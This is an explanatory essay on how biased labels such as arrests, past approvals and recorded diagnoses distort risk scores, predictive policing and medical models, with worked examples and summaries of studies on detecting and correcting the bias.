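Much of the debate about bias in risk scores has not questioned the use of arrests as the label. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were more likely than White ones to have received a high score. Critics replied that defendants with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates regardless of race. Researchers later proved that a tool generally cannot meet both standards if the groups' re-arrest rates differ. Both standards rely on re-arrests, so neither could show whether the label itself was biased. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the field in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and concluded that most tests for bias still effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few researchers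 had tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce into the scores.

The Tennessee figures suggest that a person who commits one simple assault after release has a 26% chance of a label of 1 in Memphis and a 54% chance in Nashville. A statewide model would rate people like the Memphis defendant as about half as risky as people like the Nashville defendant, even though both did the same thing. This error would favor a mostly Black group of defendants and harm any future victims. A developer who saw only the re-arrest data might try to correct a racial gap in the predictions and make the errors worse. Fogliato and colleagues expect that a general score could similarly understate the risk of people who commit sex offenses, because arrests for rape are uncommon.

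For all offenses together, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Zilka and colleagues calculated four scores for 10,000 people in court records from Harris County, Texas. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment and one from the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, both of which US courts use before trial. The fourth was the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a British tool. None of the four uses race as an input. They first compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, and found only small differences in scores.

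Comparing people with the same number of arrests has the same weakness as the scores, because both use arrests to measure crime. Suppose police make an arrest for 1 in 10 offenses by Black men and 1 in 20 by White men. A Black man with one arrest has committed 10 offenses on average, and a White man with one arrest has committed 20. If the tool scores them equally, it looks fair by this comparison, even though the White man has committed twice as many offenses on average.

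To match people on offending instead, the researchers estimated how many crimes were missing from the records. For each type of crime and each group by age, sex and race, they divided the number of arrests by an arrest rate from the national surveys, then subtracted the arrests to get the number of crimes that had not led to one. They used a computer to assign these crimes at random to people in the same group, favoring those who already had more arrests for that crime. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

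| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests plus estimated unrecorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Because Black people have higher arrest rates in the surveys, the direction of the change is almost automatic. Only its size is new information, and that is uncertain because the researchers had to apply national arrest rates to a single county and no public data show how unrecorded crime is distributed among individuals. The figures in the table also assume that people who already had records committed all of the estimated crime. When the researchers estimated that share from data instead, the gaps were slightly smaller, and the overall pattern held under the other assumptions they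 tried. Their results for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that racial bias in COMPAS gave Black people in ProPublica's data scores 12.42% to 19.01% higher than those of otherwise similar people of other races. Of their three methods, the one that produced the highest figure gives extra weight to people with characteristics that are rare in their racial group, so that the groups become comparable. The second method, which pairs similar people and discards the rest, gave 12.42%, 15.90% or 17.55%, depending on the rule for choosing pairs. The third, a machine-learning method called a causal forest, sorts people into many small groups with similar characteristics and compares scores within them, and it also gave 12.42%.

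All three methods assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects the score and differs by race. The researchers say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables in the article's appendix include no count of previous arrests. They include age, sex, marital status and whether the person was in jail or on probation. Some of the 12% to 19% may therefore reflect longer arrest records, which could themselves result from more offending, more policing or both. The analysis also used the COMPAS score as its outcome rather than arrests, so the estimate describes a gap in scores and provides little evidence of how far arrests misrepresent crime.

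### Forecasts for places

Place-based forecasting, or predictive policing, uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. One well-known system, PredPol, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. It assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, like a shock followed by aftershocks. The expected rate in an area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate, each tᵢ is the time of a past incident, θ is the strength of the aftershocks and ω is how quickly they fade. The only data in the formula are recorded incidents. PredPol therefore predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime occurs.

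In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol by police in Oakland, California, to look for drug crime. They trained it on the city's police records. To estimate drug crime independently of the police, they created a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health data. When extra patrols in the simulation led to extra discoveries, the forecasts moved further from this estimate and kept pointing officers to the same neighborhoods, many of them poor or with large minority populations.

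This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's decisions shape the records on which it is next trained. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically why it happens. They imagined a department with one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colors represents the department's current belief about where crime is. Each day works as follows:

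1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching neighborhood.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the neighborhood's true crime rate.
3. The ball goes back in the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same color goes in with it.

The model's assumptions are favorable to the police, because the officer is equally good at finding crime in both neighborhoods and every record is true. The only flaw is that the neighborhood without the officer produces no records.

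If the two crime rates are equal, the officer should spend half the time in each neighborhood. Instead, the share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with three red balls and one black, the long-run share of patrols going to A will average 75%. The department never learns that the neighborhoods have the same crime rate, and its old records influence patrols indefinitely.

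If the rates differ, the outcome is worse. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next added ball is red is

n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The neighborhood with the higher rate gains on the other, gets more visits as a result, and gains further. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, a fair division would give B about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually approaches 100%.

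Reaching that outcome can take a very long time when the rates are this close. If each count grew exactly in line with its average rate and the two began equal, B's records would have to grow to 2,048 times their starting number before B received even twice as many patrols as A. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up. Another version of the model was based on two Oakland neighborhoods and removed 1% of the balls each day so that old records faded. The busier neighborhood's fair share of patrols was 56.7%, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

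Real departments also receive calls from residents, regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the loop but does not eliminate it. Under their formula, if reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true rates, then at rates of 10% and 11% B ends up with 53.6% of patrols, slightly above its fair share of 52.4%. At rates of 10% and 20%, it gets 73.2% instead of 66.7%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offenses that residents rarely report, such as drug use, and much less to burglary or assault.

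In their correction, the department draws a second ball after the officer finds a crime and adds the new one only if the second has the other color. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the crimes its officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With p as A's share of patrols, the chance of adding a ball is p × λ_A × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p for B. Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so the two neighborhoods gain balls in proportion to their true crime rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

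Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to the discovered incidents they fed into PredPol, without changing the program. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the forecasts then varied widely around the correct split. The filter works because a department knows where it sent its officers. For most labels, nobody knows what access produced the record, so the same correction isn't possible. The filter also depends on discoveries and reports reflecting true crime rates. If officers search people more aggressively in one neighborhood, or residents of another rarely call the police, the records will stay biased even after the filter removes the feedback loop.

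### Is predictive policing worse than what it replaces?

Police concentrated patrols in high-crime areas long before they had this software. In conventional hot-spot policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters, which can create the same loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (February 2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues compared the two approaches using Baltimore crime records. They simulated 300 days of patrols with PredPol and with two versions of hot-spot mapping, one using the past month's crimes and the other a longer history. They tested each method under all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, reports from residents or none, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. After each simulated day, they added only the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported to the records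 used for the next day.

All the methods showed feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight conditions. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in five conditions when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police relative to crime. But inequality among neighborhoods grew over time in all eight conditions with PredPol, and in only three with the long-history map. By the last day, that map was the most accurate method in six conditions, so PredPol's advantage might not last in a longer simulation.

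The direction of the bias also depended on which records PredPol used. It increasingly concentrated officers in Black neighborhoods when it used records of aggravated assaults, but in most conditions it shifted them toward White neighborhoods when it used records of all crimes.

These results do not contradict the Oakland simulation, because the two studies used different standards. Lum and Isaac compared patrols with an estimate of drug use from a non-police source. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that had occurred and, in the conditions that included crime reports, gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported. Their study can show how each method amplifies differences in the records, but it cannot detect bias already in them. It does support a comparison between predictive software and the maps that a city would probably return to if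 it dropped the software, which are based on the same data. Critics of predictive policing often leave out this comparison.

Forecasts can also affect individuals' risk scores. Someone who lives where the software sends more patrols is more likely to get an arrest record, which a court then uses the next time it calculates that person's risk. Zilka and colleagues warn that predictive policing could make risk scores less reliable in this way.

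### Would a different record be better?

Counting only violent arrests removes the drug and traffic offenses for which police discretion is greatest. In the Harris County study, the gap was smaller in the Public Safety Assessment's violent score than in its general score under both kinds of matching. Violent arrest is probably the best available label for reducing racial bias on average. It would not fix the difference between Memphis and Nashville, and a court could not use it to estimate the risk of other crimes.

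Using convictions as the label should exclude some wrongful arrests, because a court has reviewed the evidence. But a conviction normally requires an arrest first, so the label still reflects policing, as well as decisions by prosecutors and courts. Zilka and colleagues expect racial disparities at that stage too.

Victims' reports are attractive for crime forecasts because they don't depend on patrols. But they are missing for offenses without a direct victim and for about half of violent offenses, and reporting rates vary from place to place. In a simulation of Bogotá described by Semsar and colleagues, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2021) generated artificial crimes and removed some according to each district's actual reporting rate. Two forecasting models then predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime. Victims' reports are also limited as a basis for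 scoring individuals, because many victims of property crime never see the offender. Victim surveys capture unreported crimes but don't identify offenders, so researchers can use them to check a score but not as labels to train one.

Hospital and ambulance records offer another check on where violence occurs because they don't depend on where officers patrol, though they miss injured people who don't seek care. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that analysts can combine these records with police data to identify places with persistent violence.

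Better labels would not satisfy everyone. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain to judge 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable in specific settings with rigorous checks. All four that rated scores for individuals' risk of reoffending called them unacceptable, mainly because they objected to predicting a person's future crimes, not to how the tools work. The organizers recruited most participants through a police program on racial disparities, so the participants' views may not be typical of the police or the public.

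## What can a model learn from past approvals?

What a model learns from past approvals depends on which part of the record serves as the label. If the label is the approval itself, such as a job offer or a university place, the model learns to imitate the people who decided, including any prejudice they had. If the label is what happened next, such as whether a borrower repaid, the model learns about results, but only for people who were approved. A group that faced a stricter standard looks worse in a record of approvals but may look better in a record of results, because only its strongest applicants were approved.

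### Imitating the people who decided

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, and about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so the first screening mattered a great deal. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules that reproduced their choices.

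In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the applicants, and their grades had a correlation of 90–95%, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. But the test measured only how closely the program's grades matched the assessors' grades. If the assessors marked down women and people with foreign names, a program that did the same would pass more easily than one that didn't.

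The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The editorial concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system."

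This was not apparent from the school's student body, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many had entered through clearing, the process that fills leftover places after exam results are released. Some 37% of non-Caucasian students had entered that way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. The exam results of students who entered through clearing were evidence of merit that did not depend on the assessors' opinions. Employers and lenders rarely get such evidence about people they have turned down.

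Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a better-known case. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters investigation published in Arab News, reports that a team formed in 2014 built 500 models from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected those faults but could not rule out others. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Recruiters had looked at the tool's rankings but never relied on them alone.

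People usually blame Amazon's past hiring decisions. Islev and colleagues suggest that if the models lacked some information that mattered for the job and was correlated with gender, they could have used words like "women's" as a proxy for it even if the labels were fair. Public accounts of the tool aren't detailed enough to decide between the two explanations.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

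Islev and colleagues could separate these explanations in their experiment because they had added the bias to the reviewers' scores themselves and knew each original label. Their data came from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle of the master's program.

To measure bias, they adapted a method from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. They used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, with different pronouns, titles, family terms and single-sex organizations. They also replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country. A model's bias was the average score it gave the male versions minus the average it gave the female versions.

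The first models they tested used text embeddings, the strings of numbers that had revealed gender so reliably. When trained on the reviewers' original scores, the model favored women by 0.67 points. With 2.5 points added to men's scores and 2.5 taken from women's, on average, their formula gives

−0.67 + 0.912 × 5 = 3.9 points in favor of men

on a scale where most applicants had scored between 10 and 17. The measured bias closely matched the formula.

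The effect on the ranking can be larger than the effect on the scores. Embeddings identify gender almost perfectly but capture an applicant's quality less well, so the predictions keep most of the artificial gap and lose some of the real differences between applicants. As the researchers increased the bias, less qualified men displaced more qualified women, and the average original score of the top fifth fell.

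The 0.67-point advantage for women almost disappeared when the researchers gave the model more information, including details of applicants' academic records. The embeddings had probably missed something relevant that was correlated with gender, as may have happened at Amazon, so the advantage doesn't mean that reviewers had favored women.

The researchers then replaced the embeddings with a rubric. They and the admissions staff drew up 396 measures of what the program looks for. Of these, 335 covered academic performance (such as grades in microeconomics), 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. A language model rated every application on each measure, and the researchers trained a new model on those ratings, still using the biased scores as labels.

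Swapping an applicant's gender now made almost no difference to the prediction. At every level of artificial bias, the top fifth chosen by the rubric model contained more women, and had higher original scores, than the top fifth chosen by any of the alternatives they tested:

- Removing names and gendered words before creating the embeddings left enough clues for a model to tell a random man from a random woman 81.2% of the time.
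- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias. But it also took away the points that the embeddings had given women in place of missing information, and the resulting class was less academically prepared.
- Using the rubric and embeddings together predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone, but predicted the original scores worse. A developer who had only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model.

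The last result matches the pattern that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found in synthetic patient records.

The experiment favored the rubric because the artificial penalty depended only on an applicant's gender. Real reviewers might undervalue something that women do more often, such as public service. A rubric model trained on their scores would give public service too little weight, and the gender-swap test would not detect it. The "true" scores were also reviewers' opinions, so the study shows that a rubric can remove an added bias, but not that it picks the students who will do best.

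### When only approved people have a result

An institution can train a model on results, such as loan repayment or graduation, instead of its staff's past decisions. But it can record these results only for people it approved.

Suppose 300 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and all 600 look the same on paper. A loan officer meets them and learns something their files don't contain, such as how secure their jobs are. In each group, 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, 100 have an 80% chance and 100 have a 50% chance. If everyone got a loan, 225 people in each group, or 75%, would repay.

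The officer approves anyone in group A with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but requires 90% for group B. In group A, 200 people get loans and 175 repay. In group B, 100 get loans and 95 repay. The table shows what a model that fits its training data perfectly would predict for each group.

| Label | People in the training data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
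| Approved | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Repaid | Approved applicants only | 87.5% | 95% |
| Repaid, with refused applicants counted as not repaying | All applicants | 58% | 32% |
| Would repay if approved (unrecorded) | All applicants | 75% | 75% |

The officer's bias against group B carries over when the label is approval, or when the lender counts refused applicants as failures. It reverses when the lender uses repayment and leaves refused applicants out. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal" and prove that it holds generally under certain conditions. Among people who look the same on paper,

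predicted repayment = true average for the group + average unrecorded advantage of those approved

A stricter bar raises the second term but does not change the first. In the example, the second term is 12.5 percentage points for group A and 20 for group B.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. In this setting, biased officers search members of the disfavored group on weaker suspicion, so they find contraband less often. The researchers removed some searches from the data to create different degrees of bias against Black people. As the bias increased, a model trained on whether searches had found contraband placed fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier, while models trained to predict the search itself, or trained on labels that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, placed more.

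Bias reversal occurs only if the decider had useful information missing from the data, the model can identify a person's group at least indirectly, and the result is measured fairly. The last condition often fails in hiring. If the manager who set a stricter bar for some applicants also writes their performance reviews, the label may still carry the manager's bias.

Even when the conditions hold, the predictions are wrong for both groups. If a lender replaced its officer with the model in the example, it might expect nearly all 600 applicants to repay and so approve them all, and 25% would default. The lender would not discover the error by testing the model on past borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that evaluating credit models only on approved applicants misled researchers about the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

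Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts succeeds. Each retraining then favors the most extreme version of the model available, because there are no results from refused people to correct it.

### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders call this problem reject inference. One method trains a model on approved applicants and uses its predictions to fill in the missing results. In the example, this method would predict a 95% chance of repayment for the people in group B whom the officer refused, but their real average is 65%.

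Another method, augmentation, gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that this method assumes the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the application. The assumption is reasonable if a fixed formula made the decision from recorded data. It fails if an officer also used an interview, and in the example augmentation would leave the 95% unchanged. A third method, developed by the economist James Heckman, models approval and default together to allow for unrecorded factors that affect both. It requires assumptions about how those factors are related, which the lender cannot fully check without results for the people it refused.

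Some lenders can find out how refused applicants handled other debts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports to follow mortgage applicants whether or not they got the mortgage. More than 90% had at least one loan on their report, and refused applicants had higher default rates across loan types. Blattner and Nelson could check how well defaults on other loans predicted mortgage defaults only among people with mortgages, so they had to assume that the relationship was similar for everyone else. A lender that relied on this method would also know least about applicants with the least past access to credit, such as those who have never been able to borrow.

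Without such assumptions, a lender can calculate only a range for each group's repayment rate. In group B, 95 people repaid and 200 have no result. The group's true rate is 32% if none of those 200 would have repaid and 98% if all of them would have. The range for group A is 58% to 92%. The ranges overlap, so the records cannot show which group is the better risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. An exact answer is possible only if the recorded data account for who was selected and every kind of person had some chance of selection. If the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data, the paper can give only a partial answer.

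### Lenient officers and random approvals

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose the lender assigns applications at random, and a more lenient officer applies the 80% bar to another 300 people from group B. This officer approves 200 of them, and 175 repay. That is 100 more loans and 80 more repayments than the strict officer had, so the people whom only the strict officer would refuse repay about 80% of the time.

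The same idea can test a model. An analyst takes the lenient officer's borrowers, whose results are known, and has the model reject the riskiest until its approval rate matches the strict officer's. If the remaining borrowers defaulted less often than the strict officer's, the model made better choices. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed this kind of approach in 2017, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes the advantage that nobody has to guess all the missing results.

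The comparison takes little extra work because it uses decisions that people have already made. But it is only valid if the officers received similar applicants. To read the 80% as the repayment rate of the extra borrowers, the analyst must also assume that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. That assumption fails if the officers look for different qualities. Comparing officers also provides no information about the 100 people whom even the most lenient officer refused.

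A lender can learn about people it would normally reject by approving some applicants at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a dataset of 59,593 loan applications. Kreditech, a German lender, granted small loans to 1,967 of these applicants, about 3%, without scoring them. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of normally accepted customers. If 10% of normal customers defaulted, the experiment would have produced about 138 more defaults than the same number of normal loans. The lender loses money on defaults, and the borrowers may end up with debts they cannot pay and damaged credit records.

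Small experiments are cheaper but less informative. If the lender in the example approved 30 people from group B at random, its estimate of the 75% repayment rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Rather than choosing people at random, it could choose the cases it would learn the most from. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank missing results by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, for a given model and a given measure of extreme losses.

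Randomization can also keep a model's own decisions from distorting later measurements of its performance. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) examines models that send doctors alerts advising against blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the alerts, the hospital never gets results for the cases the model found easiest, and the model appears to get worse. In simulations with Stanford patient records, the usual measure of performance came out up to 20% too low. The paper proposes withholding a random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, it counts each resulting test 20 times to make up for the tests that the other alerts prevented. This recovered the model's true performance in the simulations. Withholding these alerts leads only to some unnecessary blood tests, but random approval would be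 much harder to defend for a risky operation or the release of a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous.

### Diseases that only a test can reveal

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes results that exist but stay hidden from results that never occur. An untested patient either has a disease or doesn't, but a loan that was never made can't be repaid or defaulted on. In principle, hospitals can therefore find out later whether some untested patients have the disease. In the meantime, a model trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients in the wrong order.

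*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models were meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure that they perform on few patients. The researchers trained three models on catheterized emergency patients at a US hospital. The label was whether the patient had a stent or bypass operation within 10 days.

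A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among 65,854 emergency visits in which doctors ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems or death over the next 30 days. In this untested group, patients the models ranked higher tended to be at lower risk.

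Some forms of the disease, such as unstable angina, may not appear on an ECG. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have the disease. Doctors test 50 of them because of their symptoms, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 95 tested patients, 50 (53%) have the disease, compared with 50 of the 905 untested patients (6%). A model trained only on the ECGs and results of tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a warning sign.

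To check this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using ECGs from about 17,000 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China. They then applied the models to the untested US patients. The models for three types of heart attack still worked, with scores from 0.680 to 0.709, but the model for unstable angina scored 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a serious problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those it rated most at risk.

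These results fit the explanation well, but the researchers could not observe which untested patients had the disease. They used later heart problems and deaths instead, which can have other causes, and this change of outcome may explain some of the first three models' poor performance. The comparison between forms of the disease is stronger evidence because it used the same patients and outcomes throughout. In a simulation, reweighting the tested patients corrected the ranking only when the weights used both their ECGs and the information that had led doctors to order the test.

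Unequal access to testing also skews a model's risk estimates between groups, in a direction that depends on how developers treat untested patients. If developers count these patients as healthy, which Rambachan and Roth describe as common in some medical research, a group that gets fewer tests will appear healthier than it is. If they leave untested patients out, and doctors test that group only when the signs are strong, the model will tend to overestimate the group's risk. Schubert and colleagues recommend checking models against later outcomes among untested patients, but a hospital will record a heart attack, for example, only if the patient gets there.

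## How can the gap be found and corrected when need was never recorded?

Analysts can find the gap by comparing people from different groups who have the same score, using a measure of need that depends less on access than the label does. Almost every such measure still depends partly on access, so analysts can detect a gap more reliably than they can measure its exact size. Correcting the gap is harder because every method needs information missing from the original records, such as the true condition of a small sample of people or the rate at which the label is wrong.

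### Why routine checks pass a biased system

Developers measure accuracy and calibration against the label itself. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, describe the usual calibration test for a criminal risk score. Researchers fit a formula that predicts re-arrest from the score, then add race. If race does not improve the prediction, the score passes.

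COMPAS passed this test in the Broward County data. It was also about equally accurate for Black and White defendants. In both groups, when police re-arrested only one of two defendants, that defendant had the higher score about 69% of the time. But police may have caught a smaller share of the White defendants who reoffended. If so, a White and a Black defendant with the same score would have the same chance of re-arrest, but the White defendant would be more likely to reoffend.

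The general test is the one Obermeyer and colleagues used on the health cost algorithm. The analyst keeps the score, replaces the label with another measure of need, and checks whether both groups have the same average need at each score.

The analyst also has to know who belongs to which group, and health records often lack reliable information about race. Analysts often estimate each person's race from their surname and neighborhood instead. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows how errors in these estimates can distort a comparison between groups, and recommends reporting results for a range of possible errors.

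### Does the replacement measure depend on access too?

It usually does. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, and a laboratory result requires a doctor who orders the test.

This matters more when access to the second measure is more unequal. In the care program, group A's bills came to $2,000 per condition and group B's to $1,500, so at a predicted cost of $6,000, patients in group A have 3 conditions and patients in group B have 4, or 33% more. If doctors diagnose 90% of the conditions in group A and 80% of those in group B, the records show 2.7 conditions in group A and 3.2 in group B, or 19% more. The test understates the gap but still detects it. The gap would disappear from the records only if diagnosis were as unequal as spending. For example, if doctors diagnosed 67.5% of group B's conditions, the records would show 2.7 in both groups.

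If a gap appears even though doctors miss more illness in the worse-served group, it is therefore strong evidence of label bias. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence of fairness, because the second measure may have the same fault as the label.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how unequal testing is in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same urgency score from a triage nurse. The table shows the share of patients in the 94,320 paired Boston visits who received each test. The Ann Arbor results were similar.

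| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Black patients got about 8% fewer blood cultures, which detect serious infections, and 12% more troponin tests, which detect heart damage. A developer who assumed that Black patients always get fewer tests would correct some labels in the wrong direction. The differences are fairly small, but the study included only people who had reached an emergency department. It also could not establish whether the paired patients were equally sick.

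The table below ranks the main alternatives, starting with those that depend most on access.

| Measure of need | What has to happen before a record exists | How access can still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | The person sees a clinician, who recognizes and records the illness | Undiagnosed people look healthy |
| Laboratory results from ordinary care | The person sees a clinician, who orders a test | Untested people have no result |
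| Surveys that include a physical examination | The person receives an invitation and accepts it | Some groups may accept less often, and answers about past diagnoses depend on past care |
| Death records | The person dies | Poor care makes death more likely at the same level of illness |
| Examinations of a random sample | A lottery selects the person | Some people may refuse, and examiners can make mistakes |

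Diagnoses come first in the table because they depend on a clinician's judgment as well as on a visit. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that social context and limited resources can influence that judgment. Laboratory values depend less on judgment, although an instrument, such as the pulse oximeter, can be less accurate for some groups.

Death records are nearly complete, but they miss conditions that cause suffering without killing, and they arrive too late to help the person who died. If poor care causes extra deaths in a group, those deaths will make the group look sicker than it was when it was scored. That may be acceptable for a program meant to prevent deaths, but it makes death a poor measure of illness alone.

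Analysts can learn more by combining measures that err in opposite directions. A count of diagnoses tends to understate illness in a group that sees doctors less often. Average laboratory results may overstate it, because doctors may test members of that group only when the signs of illness are strong. In the health cost study, both measures indicated that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, which is more convincing than either result alone.

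### Comparing labels with AEquity

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, developed a way to compare possible labels without first deciding which one is correct. Their method, AEquity, treats a label as suspect if the people it marks as high-risk in one group have records that are harder for a neural network to learn than the records of those it marks in another. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses data and then tries to reconstruct the original. For the health cost data, the method worked as follows:

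1. The researchers drew a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers of Black and White patients.
2. They sorted the patients into high-risk and low-risk categories three times, using total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions.
3. Within each category, they trained the autoencoder separately on Black and White patients. They used progressively larger samples and recorded the reconstruction error at each size.
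4. They fitted a curve to these errors and used its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, to estimate how many examples the network needed. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the group's AEq value.
5. They calculated the difference between the two groups' AEq values. The label with the smallest difference is the one the method recommends.

Among high-risk patients, the Black–White difference for total cost was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so the network required nearly 40% more examples for one group than for the other. Avoidable cost also showed a clear difference. For chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). AEquity therefore led to the same choice of label as the original study, using about a thousand patients.

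The chronic conditions label may still be biased given this result. The top of the result's confidence interval is about a third of the difference for total cost. Among low-risk patients, all three labels showed significant differences, though the smallest was for chronic conditions.

AEquity also depends on people with the same level of need having similar records in both groups. If two equally sick groups have different diseases or ages, the method could reject a good label. It could also approve a bad one. For example, a label might select mostly diabetics in one group and mostly heart patients in the other. If the two sets of records happened to be equally hard to learn, the label would pass even if one group were much sicker. Access can also affect the result directly, because people who see doctors less often have shorter records.

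A second test by Gulamali and colleagues shows why this assumption matters. They applied AEquity to a national health survey of 47,261 people, using death as the label. The Black–White difference in AEq was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so the five-year label was better by the method's criterion. But deaths are recorded whether or not the person had good access to care, so the differences probably reflect something else about the two populations, such as the ages or illnesses of the people who died. AEq values from different datasets are not directly comparable, but a large difference does not have to come from unequal access to a record.

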